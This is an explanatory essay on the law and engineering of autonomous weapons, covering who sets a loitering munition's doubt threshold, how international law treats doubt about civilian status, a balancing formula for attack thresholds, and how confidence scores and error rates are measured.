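# What commanders must know about an autonomous weapon's doubt threshold, and how their decision to deploy it is judged

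## Who decides what before an autonomous weapon attacks

An autonomous weapon, once activated by a person, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. It typically uses sensors and recognition software to search for the signature of one kind of target, such as the heat, sound or outline of a tank, and attacks when it finds a match. The person who activates it has chosen the kind of target but often does not know which particular object it will hit, or where or when, as the law professor Charles Trumbull explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

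In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, professors at the US Naval War College, responded to calls for an outright ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that the decisive moment is when a commander orders the weapon into battle, and that by then the commander must understand the values other people have built into it as well as its range and warhead.

An autonomous weapon chooses its own target. A remotely piloted drone has no crew on board, but it is not autonomous, because a human picks the target and fires. A fire-and-forget missile steers itself, but only towards a target the pilot has picked, so Schmitt and Thurnher class it as semi-autonomous. The Patriot air-defence system can select and shoot down incoming missiles while a person watches and can override it. The US Department of Defense's 2012 definition of autonomous weapons includes such supervised systems.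 An autonomous weapon does not need sophisticated software. The Phalanx gun on warships fires at incoming missiles based on criteria such as speed and altitude.

States have argued for more than a decade about which weapons count as autonomous. In early September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, agreed on a non-binding text, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Shortly before the adoption, the chair of the expert group explained the wording to delegates, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript of the session. He said that whether a system fits the text's description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. He also distinguished two ways of giving a weapon its targets. Planners may pick out a particular enemy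 formation, or they may name a class, such as armoured vehicles, and leave the weapon to determine which objects in that class to attack. In the second case the weapon still counts as autonomous.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. A conference in November 2026 gave states two more years to work on a possible accord but did not commit them to binding rules, according to AP's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists told AP that drones able to strike independently have already been used in some conflict zones, though not widely. For now, commanders who use autonomous weapons are accountable under the ordinary law of armed conflict.

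### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three rules of that law matter most here. Their main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions. The United States never joined the Protocol, but it must still follow distinction and proportionality as customary law, the unwritten rules that states accept as obligatory.

Distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives apart from civilians and civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at the former. A tank is a military objective by its nature. A bridge or a mobile-phone tower becomes one only when its location, purpose or use contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time, so its status can change within days. The Protocol requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian if there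 is doubt about whether the person is one.

Proportionality limits attacks even on lawful targets. An attack breaks this rule if the civilian harm the attacker can expect would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Both the harm and the advantage can change with circumstances. Attacking a tank beside a queue outside a bakery endangers more civilians than attacking the same tank alone in a field. In an example from Schmitt and Thurnher, destroying a command post would kill five civilians, and the military advantage is larger early in a war than when the enemy is already in disarray and close to defeat.

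Precautions are the steps an attacker must take to comply with the first two rules. The attacker must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose weapons and tactics that limit civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, including military considerations. If a surveillance drone could first narrow down where the enemy is, and nobody needs it more urgently elsewhere, the commander should send it. On Schmitt and Thurnher's reading, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon that will probably do more civilian harm than an available human-controlled one, if the human-controlled weapon is as likely to succeed and puts its operator at no significant risk.

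The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, places these duties on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, and expressly not on machines. All three rules require a judgement about particular circumstances, but there may be no one observing those circumstances when an autonomous weapon attacks, so the people responsible have to judge them in advance.

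### From the drawing board to the launch

An example is a hypothetical loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that carries a warhead and circles over an area until its software finds an enemy armoured vehicle, then dives into the vehicle.

Officials and engineers make the first decisions, perhaps years before any war. Officials decide what targets the munition should seek and how well it must perform. Choosing armoured vehicles avoids some difficulties, because they are military by nature and a change of circumstances is unlikely to turn one into a civilian object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) wants a treaty to limit autonomous weapons to objectives that are military by nature and to prohibit their use against people.

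Engineers then build the software that recognises the vehicles. Someone also has to set the doubt threshold, the degree of doubt about a target at which the weapon will not attack. Setting it means judging how much risk of hitting the wrong thing is acceptable. Schmitt and Thurnher describe a process in which a person weighs the relevant variables, sets the limit and translates it into numbers. The weapon's software only compares the doubt about a target with those numbers. They liken the resulting threshold to rules of engagement, the orders on when soldiers may fire, which can be much stricter than the law.

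The munition may also be programmed with a numerical limit on the civilian harm it may cause in hitting a target. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest that valuing an enemy tank at one civilian would generally be reasonable in high-intensity war. An officer who launches a munition programmed with that figure is acting on somebody else's judgment of how much civilian harm the target justifies.

Testers then measure how often the munition finds the vehicles it should find and how often it mistakes something else for one. The two kinds of error need separate attention because a munition can recognise nearly every armoured vehicle and still mistake some school buses for armoured vehicles, as a hypothetical weapon does in the Lieber Institute article. Testers also have to decide which conditions to try, such as weather, terrain, camouflage and enemy attempts to fool the sensors. Trumbull adds that software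 trained on synthetic data may perform somewhat differently in a new environment. The testers' figures describe the munition under the conditions they chose, so somebody else will have to judge whether the battlefield resembles those conditions.

Lawyers also examine the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon in some or all circumstances, a process known as the weapons review. US policy calls for a review of an autonomous weapon before formal development, another before the armed forces field it, and a new one if the weapon is significantly modified. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in a note on the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) page for the 2026 talks, says much of this work happens during procurement, when states also specify how people and the machine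 are to work together.

Lawyers who review a weapon can reject it if nobody could ever use it lawfully, for instance because it is inherently indiscriminate. They can also set conditions, such as keeping it out of cities. But they do not know where or when an officer will want to launch it, and their approval does not make any particular attack lawful.

### The commander and the operator

The commander makes that judgement when deciding whether to activate the munition in a given place, for a given time, against a given class of targets. The commander has intelligence about the area that the engineers never had, and may know that a village there has emptied or that refugees are moving along a road. If the munition has an adjustable doubt threshold, the commander can have it set to suit these conditions. If it does not, according to Schmitt and Thurnher, the commander must decide whether the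 munition will perform lawfully in that place with its existing values. If the commander decides that it will not, the munition is not launched.

The operator carries out the commander's decision. In the hypothetical case, she enters the boundaries of the search area and the time limit, checks that the munition has accepted them, and launches it. If a radio link allows, she watches its progress and can break off the attack. Her task is narrower than the commander's, but acting on orders does not relieve her of responsibility, and the law requires her to disobey a manifestly unlawful order.

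The commander is whoever has the authority to decide on the attack and uses it, regardless of rank. US practice gives that authority to higher levels of command as the expected harm to civilians grows, so a junior officer might approve a launch over open desert while a launch near a town would go to a senior headquarters. In an unplanned attack, the individual conducting it, such as a pilot or the commander of a ground unit calling for support, often has to weigh the civilian harm alone. A patrol leader under fire who marks a search area on a tablet and launches a loitering munition is both commander and operator. Such a person has minutes to make a decision that a headquarters might prepare for days, and probably has no lawyer or engineer to ask.

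### After launch

Once the operator launches the munition, no one can change most of the decisions behind it. Whether anyone can still change the rest depends on how its makers built it and whether the radio link holds.

| Decision | Who makes it | Who can change it after launch |
|---|---|---|
| What the software recognises as an armoured vehicle | Engineers | Nobody, though software that learns in flight may change by itself |
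| How much doubt prevents an attack | Officials and engineers, or the commander if the threshold is adjustable | The commander, if the munition accepts remote adjustment and the link holds |
| Where, for how long and against which class of targets it searches | The commander | The commander, on the same two conditions |
| Whether the mission goes ahead | The commander orders it, the operator launches | Either of them, if the munition accepts a recall and the link holds |

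Software that learns in flight would undo much of the preceding work, because the munition that attacks would differ somewhat from the one tested. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that a system cannot significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention. The weapon should also have a means of being deactivated in time, or a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

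However, communication links can fail, and armies want autonomous weapons partly because an enemy can jam the signals that remotely controlled weapons depend on. Schmitt and Thurnher advise commanders who expect jamming, or who use weapons under water, to treat the launch as probably their last chance to exercise judgement.

At twenty to twelve, the munition detects a vehicle at a crossroads. The software rates the match, the doubt falls below the threshold, and the munition dives. No person decides at that moment to attack that vehicle. Critics of autonomous weapons have concluded from such cases that the weapons cannot comply with the law, because it requires human judgements that software cannot make. Schmitt and Thurnher reply that humans still make those judgements, but earlier.

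The reply is convincing about who decides, but a judgement made earlier rests on older facts and has to cover every situation the munition might meet. The Lieber Institute article imagines a weapon that loiters for 24 hours over 100 square miles looking for tanks. It may find a tank in an open field where fighting is under way, or find the same tank an hour later in a town full of people. Trumbull points out that long-range missiles raise a similar problem, because conditions can change while they are in flight. But if a missile is aimed at a known building, its commander has only one place to consider. Schmitt and Thurnher themselves accept that the longer it has been since a human last set the weapon's parameters, the greater the risk of results the commander did not anticipate, and the less reasonable the decision to use it generally becomes.

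If the vehicle at the crossroads was a bus, investigators will trace the decision back through all of these people to the commander, who accepted a threshold that others may have set, based on tests that others ran. They will have to ask what the commander needed to know about the munition before ordering the launch, and how to judge whether the order was reasonable now that the outcome is known.

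## How much doubt the law permits before an attack

Whether it was reasonable to launch the munition depends partly on how much doubt the law allowed about the vehicle at the crossroads. Additional Protocol I contains two rules on doubt, and both serve the rule of distinction in Article 48. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) quotes the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, which describes the rule of distinction as the foundation of the codified laws of war.

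Under Article 50(1), a person "shall be considered to be a civilian" if there is doubt about whether they are one. Article 52(3) applies only to objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt about whether the enemy is using such an object to contribute effectively to military action, attackers must presume that it is not.

The law professor Arthur van Coller writes in *Redefining Doubt*, a post on the Lieber Institute's blog Articles of War, that the negotiators deliberately chose "considered" for people and "presumed" for objects. States feared that a presumption about people would cause difficulties, and they wanted wording that a soldier would readily understand. Van Coller would drop both words and tell soldiers to treat a person or object as civilian when in doubt, because that wording explains how to behave.

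Neither rule quite fits the crossroads. Article 52(3) covers an attacker who knows that a building is a school but is unsure whether enemy soldiers are using it. At the crossroads, the munition's software cannot confirm that the object is an armoured vehicle at all. Schmitt and Thurnher note that the Protocol has no general presumption that objects are civilian, but say an attack is still unlawful if the attacker unreasonably concludes that the object is military. They would assess doubt about objects in much the same way as doubt about people. If there may be passengers inside, Article 50(1) applies too, because they read it as also governing who counts as a civilian when an attacker estimates the harm an attack will do.

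### States outside the Protocol

The Protocol's doubt rules bind 174 states. The United States is not one of them, so the rules bind American commanders only if customary law or another treaty binding the United States also contains them.

The case that the rule is customary law is fairly strong when the doubt is about a person. In 2004 the appeals judges of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia treated Article 50(1) as customary in the *Blaškić* case, as Schmitt notes in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023). Van Coller found versions of the rule in military manuals from Argentina to Ukraine. However, the manuals are weaker evidence of custom than they might appear, because a state that has joined the Protocol may only be restating its treaty obligations. The law professors Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts consider the question unsettled. Adil Haque,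 a law professor at Rutgers, has argued that the rule may not have been customary in the past but that states now widely accept it.

Schmitt and Thurnher report more disagreement about the rule for objects, although the American record on it is clearer. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet contained almost the same rule. In 1999 the United States joined a treaty on mines that repeats the text of Article 52(3), and the letter submitting it to the Senate described the obligation as already customary for all weapons.

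Despite the dispute, a 2019 handbook for the US Army and Marine Corps advised troops to consider people and objects civilian when in doubt, but as a matter of practice, for operational and policy reasons. A government can drop a policy more easily than a legal obligation. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that, since the start of the current Trump administration, the Defense Department has replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force and abolished teams intended to limit civilian harm.

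### Why the law allows some doubt

A literal reading of "in case of doubt" would forbid an attack whenever the attacker had any doubt at all. Judges at the Special Court for Sierra Leone came close to this reading in *Fofana and Kondewa*, writing that attackers should presume a person to be a civilian if there is "any doubt".

But there is almost always some doubt, as the lawyer Brian Cox points out in Articles of War's *Practical Concerns Related to the Presumption of Civilian Status*. A soldier who fires at someone in enemy uniform cannot rule out that the person is a civilian wearing a dead soldier's coat. If the rule literally barred attacks whenever there was any doubt, soldiers could hardly ever fire, even to defend a town against invasion. No recognition software could satisfy the rule either, so it would prohibit autonomous weapons along with most other weapons.

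The rest of the Protocol also counts against the literal reading. It requires attackers to verify targets only as far as is feasible, a limit that would make little sense if they needed certainty. Schmitt adds that the records of the negotiations show no intention to make every doubt a bar to attack. Schmitt and Schauss (2019) had already argued in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting* that such a bar would contradict what states have done for as long as the principle of distinction has existed.

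The Yugoslavia tribunal's trial judges held in the 2003 *Galić* case that nobody may attack a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. Trumbull takes the same approach to autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute article. The law does not hold attackers liable for every mistake, but it requires them to make a reasonable assessment in good faith, based on what they know and what they should have known.

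### The reasonable attacker

Schmitt and Thurnher start from the presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian. In their view, this presumption bars an attack only when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker in the same or similar circumstances hesitate before attacking, so slight doubt is not enough.

"Hesitate" is a slightly odd word here, since people often hesitate and then go ahead. A Harvard manual on air and missile warfare uses "abstain" instead. Schmitt and Thurnher seem to mean "abstain" too, because when discussing autonomous weapons they ask whether a reasonable attacker would choose not to attack.

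Their reasonable attacker considers all the information reasonably available at the time, the safety of the attacker's own side (force protection), the military value of the target, and whether there will be another chance to attack. Force protection matters because a sentry may be killed if she waits to be sure that a car speeding towards her checkpoint is a threat. Whether there will be another chance can depend on fuel. A munition can circle round and look at the vehicle from a different angle if it has two hours of fuel left, but not if it is nearly out.

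Schmitt and Thurnher point out that an unmanned weapon need not preserve itself. Its designers could have it hold fire until somebody shoots at it, or sacrifice it to reveal whether the target is a combatant. The weapon's survival is therefore a poor reason to tolerate doubt, but the safety of nearby soldiers can still be a good one. Schmitt and Thurnher would accept more doubt about a vehicle driving towards friendly forces than about one driving away.

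To apply the test to an autonomous weapon, they imagine a reasonable human attacker with all the information the weapon has from its sensors and other sources. If she would decline to attack because of the uncertainty, the weapon should not attack either. They suggest that software could assign values to what the sensors detect. A child-sized target would be much less likely to be a combatant, and one launching a missile would be more likely to be one. They admit that it will be very difficult to write software that measures doubt precisely and accounts for the situation.

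The imaginary attacker in this comparison has only the weapon's information, so a weapon with bad sensors might seem to pass the test because it detected no sign of a bus. The duty to take precautions largely prevents this by requiring attackers to use any available sensors that would make identification more reliable, as well as outside sources if using them is feasible and would measurably help.

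### Whether the target's value should count

Suppose a surveillance aircraft observes two men in different villages, and the evidence that each is an enemy fighter leaves the same real doubt. If they are fighters, the first is a senior commander whose death would disrupt an offensive, and the second is an ordinary rifleman. Under Schmitt and Thurnher's test, it might be lawful to attack the first man but not the second.

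One could object that military value should not affect who counts as a civilian, because an enemy commander's importance has no bearing on whether a particular man is that commander.

Schmitt can answer that value affects only how great a risk of error the attacker may run, and leaves the probability that the man is a fighter unchanged. He compares this to proportionality, where a larger military advantage can justify more harm to civilians, and to precautions, where attackers need not adopt a safer method if it would mean giving up military advantage.

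This answers the objection as stated, but if both men are farmers, the first still has less protection from being killed because he happens to resemble somebody important. The comparison with proportionality does not fully justify that, because proportionality deals with people near a lawful target, whereas the farmer is himself the person the attacker aims at. In practice, the attacker also estimates the target's value, and an attacker who badly wants to kill a commander may overestimate both the commander's importance and the chance that the person targeted is that commander.

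### What states and the ICRC have said

The ICRC's commentary on the Protocol says that attackers should consider people of doubtful status civilians, and so not attack them, until they have further information. Its later guidance on civilians who take part in fighting, which Kobi Leins and Helen Durham quote in Articles of War's *To Shoot, or Not to Shoot*, is more flexible. Under it, the standard of doubt has to reflect the certainty that the attacker can reasonably achieve in the circumstances. These include the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation, and the harm that a wrong decision would probably do to the attacker's forces or to protected people.

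Schmitt reasonably cites this guidance as evidence of a broad consensus that the standard depends on context. But the ICRC's list does not mention the target's military value. The list is not meant to be complete, so military value could still count, but the list gives little support for counting it.

When it ratified the Protocol, the United Kingdom stated that Article 50(1) applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information reasonably available, and that the article does not override the duty to protect the commander's own troops. Under the British military manual, too, a person gets the benefit of the doubt once there is "substantial doubt". The word "substantial" clearly excludes trivial doubts, but a British officer who is fairly sure and still uneasy cannot tell from it whether she may fire.

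The American position changed in July 2023. Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* describes the Defense Department's Law of War Manual as authoritative legal guidance for its personnel. Articles of War's *A Commentary on the Amendments* (2023) recounts that the original 2015 edition quoted both of the Protocol's rules, then asserted that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. The edition added that, in doubtful cases, no rule prevented commanders from acting on the information they had. Its drafters worried that a presumption would probably increase the risk to civilians, according to Nasu and Watts in Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*.

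In 2016, Schmitt, Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman called the denial of a presumption clearly mistaken. In *Misdirected* (2017), Haque called the manual's position on doubt unreasonable and dangerous. Members of Congress demanded a correction in February 2023.

Under the revised American manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. If a commander has no information about whether somebody is a combatant, she must presume that the person is a civilian. She may attack despite some doubt, provided that she decides in good faith on the available information, takes feasible precautions to verify the target, and meets her other duties to reduce the risk to civilians. What is reasonable may depend on the time and resources available, the risk to civilians from a mistake,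 the risk to friendly forces, and the military advantage she expects, which the ICRC's guidance does not list.

The new American presumption is broader than the Protocol's in one respect, because it covers objects in general. Article 52(3) protects only objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and an unidentified vehicle on a road may or may not be one. Nasu and Watts have criticised the manual for going further than the Protocol's parties have agreed to go.

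Some military lawyers welcomed the revision, but *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023), a post on a Duke University blog, argued that it could endanger both soldiers and civilians. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War*, saw a significant change of interpretation but confusion about how to carry it out. Cox objected that a lawyer now has to advise a commander to presume that a target is civilian in case of doubt, but cannot tell her what degree of certainty would overcome the presumption. The Department of Defense said that the law does not stop commanders from making timely decisions based on good-faith assessments.

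Cox is right that the revision leaves open how much doubt is permitted. It settles what to do when there is no information, but a loitering munition that has detected nothing resembling an armoured vehicle would not attack anyway. When it has detected something, the manual leaves the commander to judge how much doubt is too much. Leins and Durham also ask how far anyone can expect commanders to question data that come from private companies and that an enemy may have tampered with. The same question applies to a number that the munition's software produces.

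### Haque's minimum

In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque (2012) asked how certain soldiers must be that someone is a combatant before attacking, and what risks they must accept to avoid killing civilians by mistake. He found that leading states, scholars and practitioners had embraced what he called the Balancing Approach, under which the required certainty and risk both depend on the balance of military and humanitarian considerations. Schmitt's view is an example of this approach.

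In *Killing in the Fog of War*, Haque rejects balancing and proposes a minimum level of certainty that soldiers must reach before they use deadly force, according to a seminar summary (Haque and Al-Hakim, 2012). He argues that balancing ignores the moral differences between killing people and letting them die, and between killing civilians intentionally and unintentionally.

A soldier who wrongly fires kills a civilian, while one who wrongly holds her fire lets an enemy fighter go, and he may then kill someone. Balancing weighs these deaths against each other. But if killing is worse than failing to prevent a killing, the soldier has a stronger reason to avoid the first mistake, even if each would lead to one death. The other difference supports the doubt about Schmitt's comparison with proportionality, because an attacker who mistakes a farmer for a fighter intends to kill that man, though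 not to kill a civilian.

Defenders of balancing can reply that the stakes should affect how much certainty a soldier demands. If an enemy who is let go will probably kill twenty people in the next village, many people who think killing is worse than letting die would still want the soldier to demand less certainty than she would for a man walking home. Haque's minimum has to be low enough for soldiers to accept in emergencies, or they will ignore it in the cases that matter most to them. But a minimum that low will constrain them little in ordinary cases, where something else will have to require more certainty.

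### The balance as a formula

As Schmitt describes the balancing view, an attacker may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, but concluding that the target is lawful becomes less reasonable as the harm from a misidentification grows. This view is easy to express as a formula.

Let p be the probability that the target is lawful, B the benefit of attacking it if it is, and H the harm of attacking it if it is not. Holding fire counts as zero. The expected benefit of an attack is larger than the expected harm if

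p × B > (1 − p) × H

Adding p × H to both sides gives p × (H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B)

If a wrong attack would do 19 times as much harm as a right one would do good, H is 19B and the limit is 19/20, or 0.95.

| Harm of a wrong attack | Attack only if p is above | Share of attacks exactly at the limit that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the benefit | 0.20 | 4 in 5 |
| Equal to the benefit | 0.50 | 1 in 2 |
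| 4 times the benefit | 0.80 | 1 in 5 |
| 19 times the benefit | 0.95 | 1 in 20 |
| 99 times the benefit | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |

The formula accounts for most of what a reasonable attacker considers. Schmitt says that attackers should discount a target's value for uncertainty about whether they have identified it correctly, whether the attack will destroy it, and whether destroying it will have the effect they want. In the formula, p represents the first uncertainty, and the other two reduce B.

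A chance to attack later also reduces B. Suppose H is 19B and there is a three-in-four chance of attacking the same vehicle later, after a better look. Attacking now then gains only a quarter of B compared with waiting, and the limit rises from 0.95 to about 0.99. Danger to friendly troops increases B. If the vehicle is driving towards an infantry platoon and stopping it is worth 3B, the limit falls from 0.95 to about 0.86.

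But the formula requires values for H and B, which are hard to find. One candidate for B is Schmitt and Thurnher's valuation of an enemy tank at one civilian. If the munition might mistake a bus carrying 19 people for a tank, H is 19B and the limit is 0.95. If it might mistake a van carrying only its driver for a tank, H equals B and the limit is 0.5. The formula would then allow the munition to attack when the target was only slightly more likely to be a tank than a van.

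Few people would accept that result, partly because the calculation takes a figure that Schmitt and Thurnher meant for civilians near a real tank and applies it to a civilian whom the weapon attacks directly. Haque would object to that step. The formula itself is also a problem, because the limit drops below one half when the target is valuable enough, and following the formula would then mean attacking somebody who is probably a civilian.

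Even Schmitt, the best-known advocate of balancing, needs some minimum level of certainty before an attack. In 2016 he, Hathaway and Lederman wanted the manual to recognise a presumption of civilian status at least where most of the evidence points to a civilian, or where the officer is not fairly confident that the target is lawful. In 2023 he wrote that an attacker must actually conclude that the target is a military objective, which nobody could honestly do if the probability of that were only 0.2. His disagreement with Haque is therefore partly about how high the minimum should be.

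Giving more weight to H would not have the same effect as a minimum, because a more valuable target could offset the extra weight. Multiplying H by five, to reflect the view that killing is worse than letting die, would raise the limit for the van from 0.5 to about 0.83, but a target five times as valuable would bring it back to 0.5.

### Why lawyers resist a number, and what a programmer can do

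Many lawyers who accept balancing would still reject the formula. Schmitt and Schauss argue that soldiers deciding whether to attack seldom apply a fixed, quantifiable threshold of uncertainty and instead assess many aspects of the situation. They add that no single figure can reflect the balance between military necessity and humanity in every situation. Van Coller also considers a fixed, quantifiable threshold unrealistic, because soldiers may know little about the people they see.

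This is a good argument against requiring 0.95 everywhere, but a weaker one against the formula, whose limit changes with the circumstances. A more serious problem is that there is no common unit for comparing the military advantage of destroying a tank with the deaths of bus passengers. Often nobody has a value for p either. Schmitt describes a person seen near a road with digging tools, who may be going to bury a bomb or may be a farmer or construction worker going to work. An officer watching him has no figures for how often such people turn out to be bombers, so if she said "80 per cent" she would only be putting a number on an impression.

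Armed forces have expressed the limit in words instead of numbers. American troops in Iraq had to have "reasonable certainty" about a target, and US counterterrorism strikes required "near certainty". The second sounds stricter, but neither specifies how much doubt rules out an attack. Schmitt trusts well-trained professionals to do most of the weighing intuitively. That may work for a person watching a road, who can notice something unexpected and change her mind. A programmer cannot give a munition that intuition, so however the software represents doubt, it needs a definite rule for when to call off an attack. If no one chooses the threshold deliberately, the munition will use whatever value the engineers left in the software.

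The programmer therefore has to use a number without claiming that the law prescribes it. Schmitt and Thurnher compare such thresholds to rules of engagement, and expect the thresholds to be strict, if only because no human is involved at the moment of attack. An order to attack only above 0.99 can be deliberately cautious, and need not mean that an attack at 0.98 would be illegal.

The formula can still help officials choose the instruction. They could list the conditions in which they expect to use the munition, and the civilian objects that its software is most likely to confuse with an armoured vehicle. For each combination, they would estimate H and B, erring high on H and low on B, and calculate the limit. For a full school bus, H might be 99B and the limit 0.99. At night, when Trumbull expects little chance of children being on board, H might be 4B and the limit 0.8. If the threshold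 cannot be adjusted, the munition needs the stricter limit, 0.99, in both cases. Officials should also set a minimum threshold that applies however valuable the target is, which meets part of Haque's concern.

The munition should hold its fire in situations that nobody has estimated. Schmitt and Thurnher describe the programmed limits as criteria for when a weapon must disengage or seek guidance from a human operator. If the radio link has failed, the weapon cannot reach an operator, so it must disengage.

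The officials should also record the values they assumed for H and B. A commander who knows only that the threshold is 0.95 cannot tell whether they were imagining a full bus or an empty lorry, so she cannot judge whether the threshold suits the road she is about to search. The confidence score the software reports may also differ from p. A score of 0.95 meets a limit of 0.95 only if the munition is right about 19 times in 20 when it gives that score.

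## How a weapon's doubt threshold works and how its errors are measured

At the crossroads, the munition's camera captures an image containing a vehicle. The software must reduce that image to a single number, the confidence score, before it can apply a threshold.

### From an image to a score

Recognition software of this kind usually contains a neural network, a program with very many adjustable values. Engineers train it by running labelled images through it and adjusting the values until its answers match the labels. The trained network converts each new image into a long list of numbers. If training has gone well, the lists for tanks resemble one another and differ from the lists for buses. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for US Navy and Air Force laboratories, warn in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* that this pattern arises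 naturally for the training images but is not guaranteed for others.

From the list, the network calculates a raw score for each kind of object in its training. Suppose there are three kinds, and the vehicle at the crossroads gets 5 for armoured vehicle, 2 for lorry and 1 for bus. The software then usually applies a formula called softmax, which *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) describes. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each raw score and divides each result by the total. For the armoured vehicle, that gives

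e^5 ÷ (e^5 + e^2 + e^1) = 148.4 ÷ 158.5 ≈ 0.94

This is the confidence score. By the same calculation, lorry gets about 0.05 and bus about 0.02. The shares add up to 1, as probabilities do, but the formula would turn any three raw scores into shares that add up to 1. It does not check how often vehicles with a score of 0.94 turn out to be armoured. Given a combine harvester, which is none of the three kinds, the software will still divide the total among them unless engineers have added a way to reject unfamiliar objects.

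The doubt threshold sets a minimum score. If officials allow a doubt of up to 0.10, the munition needs a score of at least 0.90 to attack. The vehicle at the crossroads scores 0.94, so the munition dives. If they had allowed only 0.05, the munition would have needed 0.95 and would have flown on.

The score covers only doubt about what kind of object the sensor has found. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of anti-radiation missiles, which home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and generally cannot tell military sources from civilian ones. Such a missile can work as its designers intended and still destroy a civilian transmitter. Similarly, an armoured ambulance might correctly score 0.99 as an armoured vehicle, although the law protects ambulances from attack.

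### What a stricter threshold costs

In an invented example, the munition flies over 1,000 vehicles, 100 military and 900 civilian. Its permissive threshold setting requires a score of 0.50, the middle one 0.80 and the strict one 0.95.

| Setting | Military vehicles it attacks | Civilian vehicles it attacks | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Share of engagements that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
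| Permissive | 95 | 45 | 95% | 5% | 32% |
| Middle | 80 | 9 | 80% | 1% | 10% |
| Strict | 50 | 1 | 50% | 0.1% | 2% |

The detection rate is the share of all military vehicles that the munition attacks, and the false-positive rate is the share of all civilian vehicles that it attacks. The share of engagements that are wrong is the number of civilian vehicles it attacks divided by the total number of vehicles it attacks, which is 45 out of 140 at the permissive setting. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which contains instructions for testing military AI, uses "recall" for the detection rate and "precision" for the share of positive identifications that are right.

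A weapon can have a low false-positive rate even when a large share of its engagements are wrong. At the permissive setting, the munition attacks only one in 20 civilian vehicles, but there are nine civilian vehicles for every military one, so these mistakes make up nearly a third of its attacks.

A stricter setting reduces false engagements but misses more targets, because the scores of targets and non-targets overlap. A tank half hidden by trees and a lorry carrying a long pipe may both score 0.70, and the munition will then attack both or neither, wherever the threshold is set. Better sensors, better software or a second look from another side might separate them, but moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other.

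The trade-off also gets worse as the threshold gets stricter. Moving from the permissive to the middle setting spares 36 civilian vehicles and lets 15 military ones escape, while moving from the middle to the strict setting spares only 8 more civilian vehicles and lets another 30 military ones escape.

Nine in ten of the attacks that the middle setting permits are right, but of the 38 that the strict setting would prevent, 8 (about one in five) hit civilian vehicles. Under the balancing formula, these 38 extra attacks are worthwhile only if a wrong attack does less than 3.75 times as much harm as a right one does good (30 ÷ 8). The permissive setting adds another 51 attacks, of which 36 are wrong. The legal question of doubt applies to each attack, so the error rate among the most doubtful permitted attacks matters as well as the munition's overall performance.

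### Why "99% accurate" is not enough

Manufacturers and officials may give a single figure for accuracy, which the US Department of Defense defines as the percentage of correct classifications over a particular set of data. Every civilian vehicle that the munition correctly ignores therefore counts as a success, and there are hundreds of them in the example.

At the permissive setting, the munition correctly attacks 95 vehicles and correctly ignores 855, so its accuracy is 95.0%. At the strict setting, it correctly attacks 50 and ignores 899, and its accuracy is 94.9%. The accuracy figures are nearly identical, but the permissive setting makes 45 false engagements and the strict setting makes only one.

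An accuracy of 99% means ten mistakes among the 1,000 vehicles. If all ten are military vehicles that the munition ignores, it attacks 90 military vehicles and no civilian ones. If all ten are civilian vehicles that it attacks, about 9% of its engagements are wrong. The accuracy figure is the same in both cases. On a road where one vehicle in 100 is military, a munition that never attacked anything would also be 99% accurate.

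Sometimes "99%" is really a detection rate. Trumbull's hypothetical weapon in the Lieber Institute article has a 99% detection rate, but it also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. Even an officer who knows both the detection rate and the false-positive rate cannot work out the share of wrong engagements without knowing roughly what share of the vehicles in the area are military.

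### Whether the scores mean what they appear to mean

*Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of research on object detection, calls a detector calibrated if its confidence scores match how often it is right. The invented munition is only partly calibrated. Of the 51 vehicles with scores of 0.95 or more, 50 are military, which matches their scores. Of the 38 with scores between 0.80 and 0.95, 30 are military, or 79%, slightly below the lowest score in that range. Of the 51 with scores between 0.50 and 0.80, only 15 are military, or 29%, whereas a calibrated munition would be right at least half the time. The scores below 0.95 are therefore too high, or overconfident, especially for the vehicles that only the permissive setting would attack.

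Testers can avoid some of this problem by counting the errors at each setting instead of relying on what the scores are supposed to mean. If the strict setting produces one false engagement in 51, it hardly matters whether the engineers labelled it 0.95 or 0.70. But the count applies only to the conditions of the test.

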